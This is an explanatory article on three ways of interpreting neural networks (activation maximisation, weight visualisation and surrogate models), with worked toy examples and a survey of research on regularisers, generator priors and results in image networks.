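# Activation maximisation, weight visualisation and surrogate models as ways of interpreting neural networks

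## What are the three ways of seeing what a network has learned?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small computing elements and has numerical settings that a computer adjusts automatically from data. Networks recognise images, write text and play board games. Their builders can usually measure how well a network performs but can seldom say what it has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Three of its methods are activation maximisation, which constructs an input that activates one element of the network as strongly as possible; weight visualisation, which displays the learned settings; and surrogate modelling, which fits a simpler model to imitate the network so that people can study the simpler model instead.

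### Units, weights and layers

A network is made of units. A unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and with the bias they total 0.87. Perhaps the most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. With ReLU, this unit's activation is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

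Units form layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional unit has a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, producing a map of where a pattern occurs. The grid can also be three-dimensional. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) describes a network that scores how well a small molecule binds to a protein. Its first layer has 32 filters, each covering a block of 3 × 3 × 3 positions for 35 types of atom, so each filter has 945 weights and the layer has 30,240.

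Terminology varies in this literature. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish units from features. A unit is part of the network, either a single neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer (a filter together with the map it produces). A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge or a patch of fur, to which some part of the network responds.

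*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual way a network is trained. The learning algorithm starts from some initial weights, measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels, and repeatedly changes the weights to reduce this error. The gradient gives the direction of each change. It is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the result rises when that number increases slightly. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights and leaves the data unchanged, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the input to change the input.

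### Why the full list of weights explains so little

The owner of a trained network can inspect every parameter in it. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had put the full weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases). A person reading one per second would need almost 89,000 years to read them all.

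Size is only part of the difficulty. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training anyone can inspect every weight and intermediate result. Yet researchers with all this information still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity, meaning that we do not know which real-world patterns the trained function encodes.

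A weight has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on what the unit's input stands for and on what later layers do with the activation. Very different lists of weights can also produce almost the same behaviour. Freedman (2019), in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, trained a network with two hidden units twice and obtained similar functions from different sets of weights. The hidden units had roughly swapped places between the two runs. Because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, even a near-copy of a network can have a list of weights that looks unfamiliar.

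Lillicrap and Kording suspect a deeper obstacle. They argue that no brief description could hold what a network learns in order to recognise everyday objects, because most of it comes from a complicated world. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, although 255,168 different games are possible, but no one has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and they think recognising objects is more like Go. They allow that they may be wrong. Even if they are right, their argument is about descriptions of a whole network that are complete enough to replace it. Whether one particular unit responds to fur is a much smaller question, and it may well have a short answer.

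Some information can also be read from raw weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could recover the layout of a simple game, but not its mechanics, from a list of about 17,000 weights.

### Three questions to put to a network

Activation maximisation, often called feature visualisation, generates an input that strongly activates a single unit. The researcher feeds in random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, shifts the input a little in that direction, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that applied the technique to an image-recognition network, describes this as using derivatives to tweak the input towards a goal. The resulting image or text need not resemble anything in the training data.

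Weight visualisation shows a unit's weights directly, without any search. In the first layer of an image network, each weight belongs to a pixel position, so the weights of one filter can be drawn as a small picture, with large values bright and small values dark. This can be done without data and without running the network.

The third way is to build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network's behaviour. A researcher collects the network's outputs on a set of inputs and fits a readable model to them, such as a short formula or a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer). This can work without access to the weights. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, contrast surrogates and other explanations produced after training with models designed to be readable. They warn that explanations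 produced after training can be misleading or unstable.

A surrogate can be judged on its fidelity and its faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is stricter and requires the explanation to describe the steps the network actually takes to reach its output. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because two procedures can produce the same outputs through different steps.

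### One linear unit, one answer

For the simplest possible unit the three questions have the same answer. Take a unit with two inputs, weights (3, −4), no bias and no ReLU. Its activation is

a = 3x₁ − 4x₂.

Without a limit on the input there is no most exciting one: (6, −8) gives 50, (60, −80) gives 500, and so on upwards. So allow only inputs of length at most 1, where the length of (x₁, x₂) is √(x₁² + x₂²). The activation equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input, times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the activation cannot exceed 5. It reaches 5 when the input has length 1 and points the same way as the weights, which happens at (0.6, −0.8):

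3 × 0.6 + (−4) × (−0.8) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

For comparison, (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, −1) gives 4. The input that activates the unit most is the weight vector divided by its length. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016) give this as a general formula for units in the first hidden layer in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) made the same observation earlier in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. In practice, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), inputs synthesised for the first convolutional layer are nearly identical to the filters if the search includes a regulariser, which is a penalty or constraint that keeps the result close to natural inputs.

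Now suppose that someone cannot see the unit's weights and tries to imitate it with a formula px₁ + qx₂ + r. Three trials are enough to find p, q and r. The input (0, 0) gives 0, so r = 0. The input (1, 0) gives 3, so p = 3. The input (0, 1) gives −4, so q = −4. The surrogate has the same weights as the unit, so its fidelity is perfect on every input.

The methods differ slightly even in this example. The synthesised input shows the direction of the weights but not their size. A unit with weights (30, −40) has the same most exciting input, and only its activation of 50 on that input distinguishes it. Adding a ReLU leaves (0.6, −0.8) as the most exciting input, since ReLU never turns a larger total into a smaller activation. But the surrogate formula is then exact only where 3x₁ is at least 4x₂. On the input (0, 1), for example, the unit outputs 0 while the formula still gives −4.

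### What a second layer changes

Stacking layers makes no difference as long as every unit is linear. One of Freedman's examples has the hidden units 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.2 and −0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1, which feed an output unit with weights −0.4 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.3. Multiplied out, the whole network is

−0.02x₂ + 0.2.

The input x₁ has no effect on the output, because the output layer exactly cancels its contributions through the two hidden units. Both units have a non-zero weight on x₁, so a reader who looked only at them would conclude that it matters.

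With ReLU between the layers, the network no longer collapses into one formula. The university course notes *Neural Networks* describe it as piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. The formula changes wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. The three methods can then give different answers. A search for an input that strongly activates a unit may find several peaks, and Paria and colleagues note that a closed formula for the best input is hard to obtain. A second-layer unit's weights multiply the activations of other units, so they no longer correspond to pixels. A single linear surrogate can match the network in one region and fail in the next.

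Many units in deeper layers pose a further problem because they respond to several unrelated features. Such units are called polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The leading explanation, though disputed, is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. For example, two linear units can represent three features if their activations are treated as coordinates in a plane and the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature occurs alone, the pair of activations identifies it, but the activation of either unit alone mixes at least two features. The features interfere with each other when they occur together, so the scheme works best when they rarely do.

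### Where the methods came from

The difficulty of interpreting weights beyond the first layer also shaped the history of the field. Pictures of learned first-layer weights were already common by 2009. Networks trained on handwritten digits typically had filters that looked like pen strokes, and those trained on photographs had edge detectors. Erhan and colleagues, who wanted to visualise features in later layers, gave activation maximisation its name that year. Progress was slow at first, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) still described feature visualisation as mostly limited to the first layer, where researchers can project features back onto pixels. Surrogate models developed separately, from work in the 1990s that extracted if-then rules and decision trees from trained networks.

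### A network small enough to check by hand

The smallest useful test case for all three methods has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The weights are (1, −1) for h₁, (−1, 1) for h₂ and (1, 1) for the output, and every bias is 0. If x₁ is larger, h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is 0; if x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is x₂ − x₁. The output y is therefore the distance between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. The values for inputs of 0 and 1 are as follows.

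| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these four inputs the network computes "exactly one of the two", a function called exclusive or, or XOR. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute XOR. Such a unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A linear formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b cannot compute it either. The top row of the table requires b to be 0, and the two middle rows then require both weights to be 1, so the formula gives 2 for the bottom row, where the answer should be 0.

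Freedman trained small ReLU networks on the four rows alone, and some of them learned this network's function, |x₁ − x₂|. Most of those that succeeded learned another function, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is also the solution in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Both functions fit all four rows perfectly, but for the input (0.75, 0.5), which is not in the table, the first gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.75.

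## How is an input that strongly excites a unit synthesised?

Activation maximisation turns the question of what excites a unit into a search. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on the input x. The aim is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where "argmax" means the x that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is the regulariser, which is larger for less natural inputs, and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is 0, only the activation matters.

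The step-by-step search outlined in the previous section is called gradient ascent. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to x, each step is

x ← x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)].

The step size is η. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses a more flexible version, x ← r(x + η∇a(x)), which takes a step that raises the activation and then applies an operation r, such as a slight blur. This operation need not correspond to any penalty.

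### The steps of the search

The researcher first chooses a target, which can be a single neuron (one position in a channel's map), a whole channel, or a combination of units. *Feature Visualization* used whole channels for most of its pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a combination of units, looking for images whose activations in a layer point in a direction that stands for a concept such as "car".

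In an image classifier, the target is often a class. The last layer computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each class's e^score by the sum of e^score over all classes. With two classes scoring 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising its score to 4 increases this to 0.98, but so does lowering the other score to −2. Maximising the probability can therefore suppress the other classes without adding anything typical of the chosen one. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) maximises the score before softmax. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from maximising scores, but mentions another possible reason, that softmax is hard to optimise through.

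The next step is to choose a starting input. Erhan and colleagues gave every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. The 2013 work on class scores started from an image of zeros, and *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes starting from the average training image plus a little noise. The final image then depended on the particular noise drawn.

The computer then calculates the gradient with backpropagation, which also supplies the slopes for training, and uses it to change the input. This works for images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text needs other techniques because words can't. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset, with length defined as for the two-number inputs above. Without some such limit, the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

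Finally, the search needs a stopping rule. Erhan and colleagues ended the search when the activation had almost stopped rising. Later work mostly fixes the number of steps in advance, at 2,560 in *Feature Visualization* and 1,000 in Zhu and Cangelosi's *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). With a fixed number of steps, the search may stop before it reaches a peak. According to *Feature Visualization*, the result seems to keep improving, ever more slowly, for as long as the search runs.

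### The example network has two answers

The network defined at the end of the previous section computes y = |x₁ − x₂|. In this example, y is the target, inputs can have length at most 1, and the step size is 0.1. If the search starts at (0.2, 0.1), x₁ is larger than x₂, so only h₁ is active and the gradient of y is (1, −1). The first step adds 0.1 to x₁ and subtracts 0.1 from x₂, which gives (0.3, 0).

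After six steps the input is (0.8, −0.5). The seventh step moves it to (0.9, −0.6), which has length 1.08, so the search divides both numbers by 1.08. Every later step also takes the input outside the permitted circle, and rescaling returns it to a point a little further round the circle each time.

| Step | Input | Activation y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.00) | 0.30 |
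| 6 | (0.80, −0.50) | 1.30 |
| 7 | (0.83, −0.55) | 1.39 |
| 20 | (0.73, −0.68) | 1.41 |
| 40 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |

No permitted input does better. For any two numbers,

(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)² = 2(x₁² + x₂²),

and the right-hand side is at most 2 when the length is at most 1. So |x₁ − x₂| cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

A search from (0.1, 0.2) moves in the opposite direction, because the gradient there is (−1, 1). It ends at (−0.71, 0.71), also with an activation of 1.41. A single run finds only one of these two equally strong inputs, so someone who ran the search once might conclude that the output unit responds only to a large x₁ and a small x₂.

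Both synthesised inputs also lie outside the data. The four inputs in the network's table contain only zeros and ones and never give a y above 1, while the synthesised inputs contain a negative number and give 1.41. Something similar happens in large networks. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, and the synthesised image activated the model's face-selective area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

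The example also shows why the exact target matters. Suppose the target is h₁ alone and the search starts at (0.1, 0.2). The total inside h₁ is −0.1, so ReLU outputs 0, and any very small change to the input leaves the output at 0. The gradient is therefore zero and the search never moves. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the total that enters the activation function. For h₁ this total is x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so the search can leave its starting point.

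Repeating a search from several random starts is an easy way to look for more peaks. Erhan and colleagues ran the search nine times per unit and were surprised to find roughly the same pattern almost every time. However, their images were tiny, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or pieces of photographs of 12 × 12. On pieces of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern.

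### Why unconstrained searches produce noise

On a large image network, gradient ascent without a regulariser produces something close to television static. The picture is full of high frequencies, meaning brightness that changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and the network nevertheless responds to it strongly. Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Yosinski and colleagues used colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose that the activation has a slope of only 0.001, upwards or downwards, for each of them. Changing every number by 0.01 in its favourable direction then raises the activation by

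154,587 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.5,

although no single change would be visible. Adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit the same accumulation of small effects. Nothing requires neighbouring pixels to change together, so the total change looks like noise.

The network's architecture also adds a pattern to the image. Many convolutional layers save computation by moving the filter two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two filter positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. If all weights and later slopes equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates 1, 2, 1, 2, and every step of the search adds these stripes to the image. In two dimensions they form a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which summarise each small block of positions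 by one number, have a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* treats both kinds of layer as an important part of the explanation but says that nobody fully understands the patterns.

The noise reflects a real property of the network, since it does strongly activate the unit. But it reveals little about how the unit responds to photographs, which almost never contain such patterns. *Probing the Probes* found in 2025 that plain optimisation still often produced high-frequency artefacts with newer models.

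### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The simplest remedy penalises large pixel values. With R(x) equal to the squared length of the input, the example network's search from (0.2, 0.1) ends at (1/(2λ), −1/(2λ)), which is (0.5, −0.5) for λ = 1 and (1, −1) for λ = 0.5. Changing λ changes the size of the answer but not its direction, which depends on the network. Yosinski and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying the image by a number slightly below 1 after every step, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Neither method does much against fine noise, because a noisy image and a smooth one can have the same length.

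Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, neighbours differ by 1 three times, so the total variation is 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a single edge and a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages stripes more than a clean edge. *SALVE* (2025) still combines total variation with a penalty on length.

Blurring changes the image directly, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a long row that alternates between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 everywhere, so the stripes vanish. An edge survives but softens, with 0, 0, 1, 1 becoming 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. But if a unit responds to sharp edges or fine fur, blurring also removes part of what the researcher wants to see.

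Yosinski and colleagues added two operations that set unimportant pixels to zero, so that the picture shows only the parts that matter. They chose the strengths of all the operations by random search and found that they worked better together than separately.

Another method randomly transforms the image before each step, by shifting it a few pixels (jitter), rotating it slightly or resizing it, so that the search maximises the average activation over these versions. The stripes in the gradient depend on how the image lines up with the filter positions. After a shift of one pixel, the slopes 1, 2, 1, 2 become 2, 1, 2, 1, and the two average to 1.5 everywhere. But a drawing of an eye excites an eye detector just as well after the same shift. Small shifts therefore remove much of the noise without preventing sharp detail, which is probably why almost every later method includes them.

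### Building the image from waves

Any image is a sum of waves, some slow (broad patches of light and dark) and some fast (fine detail). The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. *Feature Visualization* uses it to adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, with larger scales for slow waves. Suppose a slow wave has a scale of 10 and a fast one a scale of 1, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. In plain gradient ascent, the slow wave then moves 100 times as far in one step as the fast one, because the scale enters once when the computer calculates the slope and again when it converts the result back into pixels. The method treats colours similarly, since the red, green and blue values of real photographs rise and fall together.

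This does not change the objective or its peaks, but it does change which peak the search reaches and how soon. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The article's full recipe also transforms the image at every step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, resizing it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels.

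The recipe worked well on the convolutional networks of its time but less well on later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tried it on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, however many transformations they used.

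Their own method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude, or strength, at the average for a collection of real photographs. The search can change only the phase, which determines where the wave's crests lie. Fine noise can no longer build up, because the total strength of the fast waves never changes. The choice is based on experiments with human vision, in which people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for instance, appears where many waves line up. MACO also needs no λ, has half as many adjustable numbers, and uses two random transformations instead of about a dozen.

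Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognised the synthesised pictures. When the pictures were made for classes of ResNetV2, a convolutional network, the older network VGG16 named the right class for 90 per cent of the MACO pictures and 20 per cent of those from the earlier Fourier method. For pictures made for a vision transformer, the figures were 50 and 30 per cent.

They also recruited 174 people for a prediction task. Participants saw pictures synthesised for an output unit, then two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to say which copy would excite the unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did better than those who had seen pictures from the earlier method. Researchers had used the earlier method for six years, but its pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

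### Units in vision transformers

Vision transformers raise a second difficulty, because it is less obvious what to maximise. The network represents each patch of the image by a list of numbers called a token. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one position in this list as a channel and combined its values over all tokens, much as a convolutional channel covers all positions in an image, so they could use the same search for both kinds of network. In the first two layers of a transformer the pictures showed dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer they showed complex patterns covering the whole image. Pictures for the transformer's classes were more diffuse than those for convolutional networks, with less definite outlines.

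To check whether such patterns come from training, *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes a transformer with random weights as a control. Comparing the control's pictures with those of trained models separates what the models have learned from what the architecture and the search produce by themselves.

Individual channels may also be the wrong targets. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took the six units that contributed most to a classification, used MACO to synthesise an image that excited them all, and checked whether the network put this image in the same class as the original. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did so 92 per cent of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11 per cent of the time. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites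 the activations as a list in which only a few numbers differ from zero. When they used entries in this list as targets, the transformer's figure rose to 99 per cent, while ResNet-50's fell to 83 per cent. The search method was the same, so the transformer's low figure came largely from the choice of units.

### Letting a generator draw the picture

All the remedies so far encode rough facts about photographs, such as that they are mostly smooth. A generative model learns much more from examples. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y (the code) into a realistic image. They searched for the code whose image excites the unit:

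y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],

where ‖y‖ is the length of the code. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can only find images that the generator is able to draw. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range that real images produce, which improved the pictures considerably.

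The results looked almost like photographs, but a generator trained on photographs might produce a plausible bird whatever the unit had learned. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing normal photographs and half containing altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. For units trained on the altered images, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, respectively. The composition, colour and sharpness of the pictures therefore do depend on the unit.

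This is good evidence, but it concerns output units of networks with the same design as the one used to build the generator. The pictures were worse for networks with other designs. The generator also produced poor human and animal faces when the target was a hidden unit, so a poor picture may reflect the limits of the generator rather than the unit.

### Matching the activations of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations throughout the network are similar to those of real images related to the unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The real images are 50 random members of the class if the unit represents a class, or the 50 pieces of real images that excite the unit most if it is an inner unit.

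The comparison ignores where in the image the activations occur. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 4, 6 and 3 at four positions of the new image, and 0, 6, 0 and 1 on a real one. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so that 3 goes with 0, 4 with 0, 5 with 1 and 6 with 6. The loss is the average squared difference,

(9 + 16 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 10.25.

Reducing the loss weakens the channel at three positions and leaves the strongest activation unchanged. Ordinary activation maximisation tends to fill a picture with copies of the same eye or beak, because every copy adds to the activation. Here, the copies increase the loss unless real images also contain them.

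For inner units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. Without this weighting, matching the activations would put grass in the picture of a beak detector if most birds in the reference images stand on grass.

Görgün and colleagues checked the pictures with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. For ResNet-50, CLIP identified the class of 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 13 per cent of MACO's, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. The MACO result is hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported for the method, but the two tests used different target networks, judges and image sizes. Such scores are mainly useful for comparing methods tested in the same set-up.

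In the first of two studies, 58 participants rated pictures and described them in their own words. They rated VITAL's pictures higher, and their descriptions of those pictures were closer to the true class names. In the second study, 42 participants did the task with partly covered photographs.

| Method | Correct answers, four class units | Correct answers, nine inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
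| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Earlier Fourier method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so predictions were good with all three kinds of picture. Across the nine inner units tested, VITAL leads by about six percentage points, which is encouraging but small compared with the difference in how the pictures look. VITAL also works less well on complicated scenes, such as those for the ambulance and vacuum cleaner classes, and its pictures for some transformer classes do not show the object clearly.

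### Units with several kinds of preferred input

The example network's output unit responds to two opposite inputs, and many units in image networks also respond to varied inputs. *Feature Visualization* describes one whose ordinary synthesised picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. To look for alternatives, the researcher synthesises several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective, which lowers the score when the images produce similar patterns of activation in a layer. The new pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, but all showed fur. Real images confirmed that the unit responds to fur, and it even responded to a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

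In the example network, the diversity term can measure similarity as the cosine between two inputs' hidden activations (h₁, h₂). Two copies of (0.71, −0.71) both have hidden activations (1.41, 0), so their cosine is 1 and the pair receives the full penalty. The inputs (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) have hidden activations (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so their cosine is 0 and there is no penalty. The objective therefore correctly favours showing both answers, but the diversity term does not help a search find them. If both inputs start with x₁ larger than x₂, h₂ is zero for both and the cosine stays at 1 under small changes. The term's gradient is then zero, and neither input crosses to the side where x₂ is larger.

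Different starting points solve this problem. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) begins each search from an average of real images, so each run can produce a different kind of input. It also restricts some of the changes to the centre of the picture, which reduces duplicated fragments. In the example network, searches that start at the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach the two different answers.

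According to *Feature Visualization*, a diversity term may also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. VITAL instead sorts the real images that excite a unit into groups and draws one picture for each group. For one channel of ResNet-50, this gave separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had merged into one. Because the groups come from the dataset, this method cannot reveal a kind of input that the dataset lacks.

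### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

A prior is an assumption about what inputs normally look like, and every regulariser contains one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) gives the same answer as maximising

e^a(x) × e^(−λR(x)),

because the exponential function preserves order. The second factor behaves like a probability distribution over images, in which a small R means a likely image. A total variation penalty therefore amounts to assuming that smooth images are likely, and some of the smoothness in the result will come from this assumption. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) draws a similar conclusion from a more philosophical direction: regularisation is already an interpretation, because it expresses the unit in terms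 of natural images before anyone looks at the picture.

In the example network, a stronger prior produces a more familiar input but hides part of how the unit behaves. Suppose the search must keep both inputs between 0 and 1, like the data. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), it now ends at (1, 0), which is in the table. But x₂ stops at zero only because of the constraint, so the result no longer shows that the activation would keep rising if x₂ became negative.

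Fel and colleagues measured the same trade-off between activation and naturalness in a vision transformer. Without MACO's random crops and added noise, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but a standard measure of distance from real photographs worsened from 208 to 325. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. They chose their settings by picture quality, so a person's idea of a good picture also influenced the result.

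VITAL's results depend on its reference images. When an experiment added 20 images from other classes to the references, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67 to 47 per cent, while ResNet-50 still classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly. The network under study had not changed, so the drop came entirely from the references.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the search for a single best image is part of the problem, since the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical one. If every pixel of a large image varies randomly around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, yet practically every image that this process produces is full of noise. They propose drawing samples from

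q(x) ∝ p(x)e^(βa(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets the influence of the unit. For the example network, let the four inputs in the table be equally likely and set β to 2. The two inputs with an activation of 1 then each have a probability of 0.44, and the other two have 0.06 each. A few samples will usually show both answers, and all of them are ordinary data. None will show that (0.71, −0.71) gives 1.41.

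For real images they approximate p with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture through many small corrections, and they use the gradient of the activation to steer each correction. They tested this on 100 features of an image network from the DINOv3 family, with settings that gave all methods similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a common idea. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

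A natural-image prior can make pictures clearer, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can also favour natural-looking results and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. Fel and colleagues make the same concession about MACO, noting that a picture may have to look less like a photograph to expose a spurious feature, one that the network relies on by accident.

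## What have synthesised inputs revealed in image models, brains and language models?

Synthesised inputs gave researchers an overview of what each layer of an image network responds to. The best-known case is GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Feature Visualization* includes pictures for all of its channels. They show edges in the first layer, followed by textures, more elaborate patterns, parts of objects and, in the later layers, whole objects.

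Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, had already described a similar progression, with components such as doors and leaves in the middle layers and entire buildings or trees near the end. They also showed it without choosing a unit, by picking a layer and changing a photograph to strengthen whatever was already active there. One way to do this is to maximise the sum of the squared activations. The slope of a² is 2a, which is 6 for an activation of 3 but only 2 for an activation of 1, so the search mostly amplifies what is already strong. Lower layers added strokes and ornamental patterns, and higher layers added objects. With a network trained mostly on images of animals, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird turned into a detailed bird.

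Curve detectors are among the most thoroughly checked units in GoogLeNet. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied a family of units in an early layer, each of which responds to curves facing a particular way. The synthesised pictures showed curves, which suggested what the units respond to. The researchers also examined real photographs that activated the units to different degrees, and tested the units on drawn curves whose angle they could vary. As a drawn curve turned away from one unit's preferred direction, that unit's activation fell and the activation of another unit in the family rose.

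*Feature Visualization* also synthesised inputs for random combinations of units. These often looked meaningful too, although less often than the pictures for single units, so a meaningful picture does not show that a single unit is the right thing to study. Some deliberate combinations worked as hoped. For example, adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

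### Dumbbells with arms and woks with noodles

Mordvintsev and colleagues also found a mistake this way. Their synthesised pictures for the class "dumbbell" did contain dumbbells, but always with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. Their search used only a weak prior, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar, so the arm must have come from what the network had learned. They suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

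This is a plausible guess about the training photographs, though the researchers did not report checking them. Even if most of the photographs included an arm, we could not tell from the picture how much the network relies on the arm. The network might still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor.

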